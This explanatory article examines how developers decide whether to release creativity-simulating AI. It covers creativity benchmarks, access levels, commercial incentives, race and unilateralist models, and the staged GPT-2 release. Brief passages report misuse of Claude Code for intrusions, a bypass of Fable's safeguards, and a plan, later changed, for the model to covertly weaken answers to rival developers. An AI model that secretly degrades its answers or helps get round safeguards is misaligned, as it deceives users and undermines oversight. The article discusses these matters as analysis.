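# Whether humans would release powerful AI that simulates creativity, and how such decisions are made

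## What are creativity-simulating systems, and what counts as releasing one?

A creativity-simulating system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose outputs people judge to be new and valuable, whether or not the system is creative. The outputs can be stories, pictures, songs, films, scientific ideas or mathematical proofs. Most current examples are generative models, which are programs trained on very large collections of human work to produce new work of the same kind on request. Large language models, which run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, do this with text.

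Release means giving people outside the developer any form of access to a system, from a supervised trial to a full download. Developers have repeatedly had to make decisions about release since 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months. These past decisions help answer whether humans would release powerful AI of this kind, but interpreting them takes care because "creative" and "released" can each mean many things.

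### Creativity, real or simulated

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) defined creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. Both adjectives are deliberately broad. An idea can be valuable because it is useful, beautiful or merely interesting, and "ideas" includes sculptures and jet engines as well as theories. An idea can be new to the person who has it, or new in history. The first, weaker sense is hard to apply to a language model, because outsiders seldom know what its training text contained. *Creativity in a Nutshell*, which Boden wrote for general readers, adds surprise as a third condition.

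Boden distinguished three ways of arriving at such ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style, as a street artist does when drawing new caricatures every day in the same manner. Most professional artists and scientists work this way most of the time. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style itself. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, which led to a whole branch of chemistry that the old rule had made unthinkable.

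The word "simulating" leaves open whether a machine can be creative or only appear to be. Boden regarded this as a philosophical question with no clear answer, and listed the usual arguments that a machine can't be: the creativity is the programmer's, the machine has no consciousness or values to judge its work by, and art is communication between human beings. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, rated it a better colourist than himself.

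In *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI*, Deng (2024) argued that original creativity needs felt experience and deliberate choice, and that AI has neither. If a cat walked across a keyboard and happened to type a fine poem, nobody would credit the cat with creativity. But Deng also conceded that an audience sees or hears only the finished work and often cannot recover the experience behind it. For a decision about release, this concession matters more than the argument itself, because a forged letter or a hit song affects the people who read or hear it whether or not the machine that made it is conscious.

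### How good the simulation is

The largest comparisons of people and machines use the Divergent Association Task. A person or a model lists ten words that should differ from one another as much as possible. A program converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes which other words it tends to appear with, and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors as the similarity of the two words. It then averages over all 45 pairs:

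score = 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity)

Ten words with an average similarity of 0.2 therefore score 80.

Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, gave this task to 100,000 people and to language models released between January 2023 and June 2025. They collected 500 lists from each model. Several models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the better-scoring half of the people, and the top tenth of people scored higher still. OpenAI's GPT-4 improved when the researchers raised its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random. At the highest setting, its mean score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

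The human lead at the top needs a caveat. The researchers picked the better half of the people by their scores on this very test, and then set that group's mean against the mean of all of a model's lists, good and bad. Any group chosen in that way will look strong. Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, go some way to meeting the objection, because their data include the spread of scores as well as the averages. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), a University of Hong Kong magazine article on the study, the team collected lists from 10,000 people and 200,000 responses from AI models. Both groups averaged about 79. Human scores, however, ran from around 35 to 95, while the AI scores stayed between 70 and 85. So the best people did beat the best machine lists in that sample. (The figure of 85 is no law of nature, as GPT-4's mean at high temperature already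 shows.)

The machines most clearly lack variety. In random draws of 1,000 words, the Hong Kong team found an average of 577 different words among the human answers and 181 among the AI answers. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, whereas the most common human word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of the human lists. This sameness becomes noticeable only when many people use the same system, as they can once it is released.

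Bigger models may not fix this. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the ten-word task to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A straight-line fit showed scores rising about 1.5 points with each tenfold increase in size, but a curve that flattens at the large end fitted the data better. They found the same flattening when the models wrote film synopses. Developers also change things other than size between models, so these results are evidence about scaling, not a forecast.

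Naming ten unrelated words also tests only a small part of creativity, because the task rewards distance between ideas and not connections that make sense. Models compare better with people on tests that do ask for sensible connections. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden had expected combination to be the hardest of the three kinds for AI, because it draws on a lifetime's store of cultural knowledge. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reports that people scored below every model tested on association, analogy and blending, mainly because they often failed to find a valid link. On association, for example, the mean was 22.1% for people and 59.0% for models. Training on an enormous amount of text seems to have given models much of the knowledge that Boden thought AI lacked. None of these tests measures transformational creativity, and it is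 not obvious how a short test could.

For whole pieces of writing, the result depends on who is judging. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human raters gave human stories 3.16 for creativity and AI stories 3.27, a difference well within chance, while an AI judge gave every AI story a perfect 5. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that two frontier models (models at or near the highest general capability of their time) named the right company for 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google systems. AI prose can evidently satisfy readers and still carry marks that another model can detect.

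In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three language models were given the same assignments. The writers and 131 lay readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt containing instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Lay readers preferred the AI passages in both cases.

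These were short imitations of existing styles, so the experiment provides little evidence about novels or about inventing a style. But it does show that the quality of the simulation depended on what someone could do to the model. A user with a chat window can only write prompts. Retraining a model on an author's books requires either the model itself or a service that permits fine-tuning, and the developer decides whether to provide either.

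### What a developer hands over

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Under hosted access, the file never leaves the developer's servers. Users send requests through a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs call the model. A safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and outputs it flags as harmful, may check each request before the model processes it, and a filter may check the reply before the user receives it. The server can also log who asked for what.

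When every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can still tighten a filter, retrain the model, cap the number of requests, close an account, remove a capability that turned out to be harmful, or shut the system down. The developer loses these options with open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove the filters and retrain the model themselves, and the developer has no log of these changes.

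*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out a theory of the hosted arrangement. A model is both information, in the form of a file people can copy, and a tool people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, either through the software or through procedures such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering or copying the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, because approved users could reach it only through a web page or an API.

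Shevlane argued that developers can't share some "how to" knowledge about a system and keep back only the dangerous part, because users either know too little to run the system or enough to do whatever they like with it. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot didn't work without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it in full.

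Structured access leaves a great deal of power with whoever runs the servers. Shevlane acknowledged this criticism and replied that other bodies could make the access decisions, or governments could regulate them. They could, but someone would still have to set up such an arrangement. The controls are also imperfect, since some attacks require only the ability to send queries.

### Six levels of access

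Hosting and downloading are two points on a longer scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) sorts the generative systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. The table shows what each level means in practice.

| Level | Who can use the system | Who can study it | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (DeepMind's language model Gopher) | Only the developer, sometimes only one team | Only the developer | Outsiders have none to lose |
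| Gradual or staged (GPT-2 in 2019) | A group or a version that grows with each stage | The developer and chosen partners first, others later | It can stop before the next stage; weights already published stay out |
| Hosted (the image generator Midjourney) | People using a web page or chat program | Outsiders, but only by trying inputs and looking at outputs | Yes |
| Cloud or API (GPT-3) | People and programs with an account | Outsiders, through large-scale queries and sometimes fine-tuning | Yes |
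| Downloadable (GPT-2 today) | Anyone who gets the file and has the hardware | Outsiders, including the weights, but not withheld parts such as training data | No |
| Fully open (the language model GPT-J) | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, including training data and code | No |

Further down the table, outsiders can check a system for faults more easily, but the developer has less control over what people do with it. Solaiman treated this as a trade-off, which challenges the common assumption that closed systems are safe. If only the developer can examine a system, the public has to take the developer's word for what it does. Google announced its image generator Imagen without letting outsiders use it, and Solaiman warned that hand-picked samples from closed systems give little insight into their broader abilities. Publishing a system's pictures does not count as release here, because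 outsiders cannot use the system to make others.

Hosted, API and downloadable access can each be limited or generally available. Limited access is open only to users whom the developer or a government has selected, while general availability means that any paying or registered user can get access. Restricting access works fairly well for a hosted system because the developer can cancel accounts, although users do share passwords and screens. It works much less well for a download, since one approved user can pass the file to any number of unapproved ones.

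Calling a model "downloadable" can also overstate how accessible it is. The largest models need far more computing power than a personal computer has, so few people may be able to use a model that anyone can download for free, at least until someone offers to host it.

### Staged release and internal deployment

Unlike the other five levels, staged release describes a process over time rather than a state. The term also has two meanings. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by publishing four versions in order of increasing size, so the public got the weaker ones first. For models that stay on a company's servers, the term more often means giving the full-strength system to a few users first and to more later.

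Releasing weaker versions first and releasing to fewer users first both give a developer time to watch for trouble. With weaker versions, the developer sees how the general public behaves, including criminals, but the system may be too weak to reveal harms that appear only above a certain level of ability. With fewer users, the developer observes the real system, but only in the hands of people it chose, probably for being trustworthy. It may therefore learn a good deal about the system's faults but little about how people would misuse it on purpose.

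Releases also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. A company that has let a hundred firms use a hosted model can revoke their accounts, but one that has published a small model's weights can only decline to publish the larger model's. Even weights a company withholds may leak. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, offered hosted access and planned to release the weights afterward, but they leaked 12 days later.

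Fully closed systems raise a different problem, because "closed" describes only what outsiders can do, and the company can still rely on the model every day. Using a model inside the company that built it, before release or without it, is called internal deployment. An unreleased model might write the company's software, draft its research or help design its next model, and the outsiders affected would have no way to examine it. Solaiman noted that a fully closed system's very existence may be unknown beyond a select group of staff.

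## Why would a developer release a system it thinks dangerous?

A company can use a powerful model internally without giving outsiders access, so release has to offer it something more. In October 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told investors in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also told them that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Anthropic still releases models, and ordinary incentives explain much of this without any need to assume bad faith.

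### What a company gains

The most obvious gain from releasing a model is revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It has committed to spend far more on computing, $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Its agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter. A model that customers can't use brings in little money to pay these bills. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could probably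 afford to delay one model for some months, but it would find it much harder to hold models back regularly.

In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson described a less obvious commercial motive, which he called the economic imperative. A leading model doesn't keep its lead for long, because rivals distil it by training a cheaper model on its answers, and customers may come to find the free alternatives good enough. Once customers can swap one model for another, prices fall and the profits go elsewhere, at present mostly to chip makers. Thompson concluded that AI companies need to own the "user touchpoint", the program in which people do their work, because people are slow to leave a program once they have moved their work into it. To keep users in this way, a company has to release a model they can use.

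Thompson's data imperative concerns training. Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Thompson thought real use was the most powerful source of material for this. He cited an estimate that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of use of Claude, or $14,000 worth of OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and suggested that the companies accept the loss partly to get the data. When Anthropic released its model Fable in 2026, it announced that it would keep records of all use for 30 days, even for business customers to whom it had promised to keep none. Anthropic said it wanted the records to catch people trying to get round the model's safeguards, and that it wouldn't train on them. Thompson suspected that it eventually would, but he was guessing from the company's incentives.

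Recruitment matters too, because few people can build frontier models. Thompson thought Anthropic attracted researchers by offering them the chance to build something enormously powerful and still be the sort of people who care about its dangers. That offer would presumably be less attractive if nobody outside the company could use their work.

Releasing early can increase all these gains. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that the first company into a market can secure scarce data and staff and make it hard for users to switch. But it also notes that latecomers often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and see how customers and regulators react. So even a company that cares only about profit may gain by waiting.

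Many developers care about things other than revenue. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world realise AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The benefits they had in mind included cures for diseases and higher productivity. Someone with that aim has a reason besides revenue to release a useful model, because people outside the company don't benefit much until it is released.

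### What release can cost

A developer has to weigh these gains against the harm that users or the model itself might do, and against whatever part of that harm comes back to the company as lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. How much comes back depends on whether anyone can trace the harm and hold the company responsible. Askell and colleagues gave several reasons to expect this to work poorly for AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought anything, and some of it, such as a general loss of trust in what appears online, is too diffuse to trace to one company.

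A company can't pay out more than it has, so a disaster that costs ten times its worth looks much the same to it as one that costs a thousand times its worth. Askell and colleagues therefore expected companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A prospectus is written for shareholders, so it can be expected to focus on the risks to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic's contained little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

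Release can also help rivals by giving them a model to copy and a tool for building their own. At Fable's launch, Anthropic planned to weaken the model's answers to anyone using it to develop frontier language models, without telling them. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It later changed the plan so that an older model answers such requests and the user knows this. Thompson read the original policy as a sign that Anthropic thought nobody else should be building such models at all.

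### A worked model of the decision

A small model shows how these gains and costs combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real company.

Suppose that releasing a system earns the developer an amount b. The system does harm h, which happens once, whoever releases it. The developer bears only a share s of the harm that its own release adds, and the public bears the rest. A rival releases an equivalent system with probability q, in which case the developer's own release adds no harm. On average, then, the release adds harm of (1 − q)h, and the developer holds back only if

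s(1 − q)h > b

Suppose b is 10 and h is 50. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1), the left side can't exceed 5, so the developer releases whatever its rivals do. If it bears three tenths (s = 0.3), perhaps because the law makes developers liable for more of the harm, the left side is 15(1 − q), and the developer holds back only if it puts the chance of a rival release below one third. Even a developer that cared about all the harm as if it bore it itself (s = 1) would release if it put that chance above 80%.

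Suppose two such developers, both with s = 0.3, decide at the same time. If each expects the other to hold back, releasing would gain it 10 and lose it 15, so both hold back. If each expects the other to release, its own release adds no harm and gains it 10, so both release. Both outcomes are stable because neither developer would gain by changing its decision alone.

In this version, the developers prefer the outcome in which both release. Each gets 10, and the public suffers a harm of 50, none of which the developers bear because each can blame the other. But Boston 25 News reported that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. The last column of the table adds such a loss by assuming that both developers lose a further 12 if the harm happens at all.

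| What the two developers do | Payoffs without a shared loss | Payoffs with a shared loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one releases | −5 for the one that releases, 0 for the other | −17 for the one that releases, −12 for the other |
| Both release | 10 each | −2 each |

With the shared loss, both developers would be better off if both held back. But they can still end up both releasing, because if one releases, the other loses 12 by holding back and only 2 by releasing.

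The model omits the public's benefits from release, which could outweigh the harm. It assumes that a rival's release next year is as bad as one tomorrow, and that two releases do no more harm than one. It also allows only releasing or holding back, but a real developer can give access to a few users or add safeguards that reduce h.

### The replaceability argument

According to the replaceability argument, withholding a system achieves little because someone else will soon release an equivalent. In the model, this means q is close to 1. The conclusion follows from that premise, because the harm that the developer's own release adds, (1 − q)h, is then close to zero.

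The weak point in this argument is q, which for each of the two developers depends on what the other will do, and the other is reasoning in the same way. If both accept the argument, both release, and each can truthfully say afterwards that the system would have come out anyway. The argument would have been false if both had rejected it, so it can be correct for each developer individually but only because both believe it.

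Governments also use this argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause". A Chinese official who believed the Americans wouldn't pause would reach the same conclusion.

People can also be wrong about their rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts the case of the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding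 that he had overestimated the German threat.

The argument can still hold in some cases. Some rivals will release their systems regardless of what others do, because they bear little of the harm or believe in open access, and then q is high. So the argument needs evidence about what particular rivals have built and how they behave when others hold back. Google, for example, had kept its chatbots from the public but released one within months of ChatGPT, which suggests that one company's release can make another's more likely. The claim that a rival will release soon also needs evidence, because a year's delay, unlike a week's, might give banks and hospitals time to repair their software.

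A developer may answer that it is more careful than its rivals, so releasing its system keeps customers away from worse ones. Thompson thought that Anthropic sincerely believed something like this about itself, which worried him because people convinced of their own good intentions can justify almost anything. Every developer can believe that it is the most careful, even though they can't all be right.

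### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer cared only about the common good, harmful systems would still come out too often, because of what Bostrom and colleagues called the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement of whether the step is wise. Some will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it, but only one has to act, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

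If each of n independent developers has a probability p of wrongly favouring the release of a harmful system, the probability that at least one of them releases it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 10%, the chance that at least one developer releases the system is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues derived p by treating each party's estimate as the step's true value plus a random error. If the step's harm equals one standard deviation of that error (its typical size), each party has about a 16% chance of thinking the step good, and the chance that at least one of four parties acts is about half.

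The formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors probably overlap. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of ten developers would release a harmful system would stay at 10%, the same as for a single developer. A mistake matters most with open weights, because once one developer has published them, the judgement of the other nine makes no difference.

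Bostrom and colleagues proposed three kinds of remedy. The simplest is for the parties to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This can fail because well-informed people still disagree, and because the details of a dangerous system may be unsafe to share.

A party can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting, so it should judge as if it knew its estimate was the highest. Sensible bidders at auctions lower their bids for the same reason. In one simple version of the model, a party acting alone should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two parties and to 1 with four, again measured in standard deviations of the error.

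The parties can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, for example by following an existing law or holding a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting, though Bostrom and colleagues admitted that such a rule was unlikely to be adopted. In their real example, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines for the work in February 1975.

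Group decisions raise the question of who belongs to the group. If only companies able to release a system can vote, the vote leaves out anyone who thought it too dangerous to build, as well as the millions of people it might affect. National laws don't fully solve this, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

The main objection is that deference can also block good releases. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that history does not clearly favour their advice, since much progress came from people who ignored the majority. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that people may remember the successful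 mavericks better than the harmful ones. They added that scholars in the past were too obedient, so the curse may have usefully offset this, whereas science now rewards independence. Nobody has counted the cases, so it is still unclear whether history supports deference.

Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken developer could block a good release. If each of ten developers had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, a good release would be blocked 65% of the time. Majority voting makes both kinds of error much less likely. With five independent developers and the same 10% error rate, the chance that a majority would approve a bad release or block a good one is below 1% in each case.

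### Racing and cooperating

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who do care about beating each other. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

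A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its precautions slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times its level of precautions. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

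precautions = μ/(en)

or at 1, if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings it down to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

These teams count a disaster as the loss of everything they value. They cut precautions because losing the race would also hurt them, not because the harm would fall on others. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would therefore not remove this danger.

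The danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

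The model describes a single race that ends when someone wins, whereas companies release one AI system after another. It still partly applies to release, because months of testing are a precaution that a company can cut short. Bessent also said of China, according to Axios, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." In the model, that attitude corresponds to an e close to 1, the level at which teams take the fewest precautions.

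Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accepted that competition could reduce safety in this way but argued that companies could make it rational to cooperate, meaning to keep up an acceptable level of work on safety while competing on everything else. A company will cooperate if it expects to do better that way than by cutting corners, which depends partly on how much it trusts the others to cooperate. Cooperation also becomes more attractive when everyone gains more from it, when a company loses less by being the only one to cooperate, when it gains less by cutting corners, and when it loses more if everyone cuts corners.

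The two-developer example shows how much the payoffs matter. Without the shared loss of 12, each developer holds back only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. With the shared loss, that threshold falls to 37%. Two companies that distrust each other might therefore hold back a dangerous system without trusting each other any more than before.

Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by being first, yet they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues thought the likeliest reason was that regulators, courts and customers had made failures expensive. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly also have a reason to cooperate, because one that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate later. This would work less well if AI progressed so fast that a single release could decide the contest. Industry bodies have a mixed record. Askell and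 colleagues noted that the American nuclear operators' inspection scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can punish nuclear operators who fall short.

They also wanted companies to be open about their intentions and actions, since openness builds trust. This doesn't have to conflict with the finding that knowing about capabilities makes a race more dangerous, because a company could let outsiders check how it tests its models without revealing how far ahead it is.

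Anthropic's prospectus suggests that at least one company sees its choice as depending on what others do. Mowshowitz read it as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company regardless, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. A company might behave this way whether it was waiting for others to cooperate or expected them never to agree.

### Learning from use

Developers also learn things from a release that they can't learn by themselves. They use the term "iterative deployment" for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems and correcting each one based on experience. The argument for it is that society learns about a technology only by using it. A company's testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try, and schools, courts and security teams adapt to systems they can see. If a company kept every model secret for years and then released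 a very powerful one, nobody outside the company would have had any practice dealing with it.

Misuse of hosted models provides some evidence that release reveals dangers a developer would not find through its own tests. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic reported that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. It is hard to see how tests inside the company could have revealed who would try this and how. Thompson recounted that in 2026 someone found a way round Fable's safeguards shortly after its release. But the 2025 hackers succeeded against a few of their targets, so some of the harm that developers learned from fell on organisations that had not agreed to the risk.

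A company that releases a system to learn from it also earns revenue from it, which gives the company a reason to overestimate how much it can learn. The lessons also may not apply to stronger models, and releasing weaker versions first has the same weakness.

The argument works best when the first harm is small and the developer can repair it, for example by withdrawing a hosted model that insults its users. If someone used a model to design a disease, withdrawing the model or improving the next version would not remove the disease or undo the deaths. Askell and colleagues warned that a "wait and see" approach exposes the public to whatever goes wrong in the meantime, and that irreversible or catastrophic failures become more likely as people rely on more capable systems in more areas. They thought that if AI progress came in sudden leaps, checks before release, such as industry self-regulation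 or international oversight, might work better than market reactions and lawsuits afterwards.

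## What happened when companies withheld text and image generators, 2019 to 2023?

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each built generators they thought risky or unready and kept them from the general public for a time. In every case below, someone else released a comparable generator within about 18 months. GPT-2 is the best documented case, because OpenAI treated the delay as an experiment and published what it learned.

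### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue the opening of a news story or a tale in the same style for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

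OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions and withheld the full model, the training code and the data. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People were already producing such material by hand, so OpenAI's concern was that the model would make it cheaper.

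The company said it wasn't sure that withholding the model was right, and it knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first, to give the field time to discuss what to publish, and it promised to review the policy in six months. Press coverage was less cautious and popularized the phrase "too dangerous to release".

Many academics were annoyed. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. Packt Hub collected some of the angrier posts. The machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Another researcher, Mark Riedl, said OpenAI benefited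 whatever happened, because secrecy made good work look even better while preventing anyone from replicating it.

The online magazine The Gradient published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for releasing the model. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, when people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

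In May 2019, OpenAI began releasing in stages the text generator it had withheld, and it finished on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Published a paper describing the full model |
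| May | 355 million | 23% | Shared the two larger versions with chosen partners and published samples from all four |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Published a report and a template for sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI said in May that, in deciding on the second stage, it had considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each version, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others were likely to build the same thing. It thought many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. So OpenAI was weighing the replaceability argument from early on, for one size of model at a time.

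### What the outside studies found

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes extensive negotiation over the legal terms beforehand. Researchers at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied bias and detection. The other two studies mattered most to the decision. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied whether extremists could use the model.

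Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain first tested the version of GPT-2 that was already public. They gave it the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* report on the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. They then showed 500 people the two real paragraphs followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real report. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Al Majalla, reports that 83% of those who read the real report found it credible, compared with 58% to 72% for the three fakes. About a quarter of those who read the real report said they would share it on social media, and about the same proportion said so of the least credible fake.

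*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the academic version of the study, reports in its methods appendix that each group had 125 people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The appendix also shows how much the result depended on human selection. Some of the discarded output was gibberish, including a long passage about a green Easter cake. The researchers also meant to remove stories with obvious factual errors, but one of the three that people read quoted the chairman of a congressional committee that doesn't exist. Evidently many readers either didn't notice such mistakes or didn't mind them.

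In August, OpenAI cited the 72% figure as a reason to be more cautious about releasing language models. But the figure came from a model that OpenAI had published in May, so it could not show what withholding the full model had prevented. Kreps and McCain tested the larger versions later that summer, again with hand-picked texts. In their summary, they reported that readers found both larger models' output about as credible as the *Times*, and in one case more so.

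A follow-up survey in October used stories that no human had selected. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score out of 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The gap between the last two could be due to chance. One reader complained that a story from the 355-million version described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several readers suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story they read.

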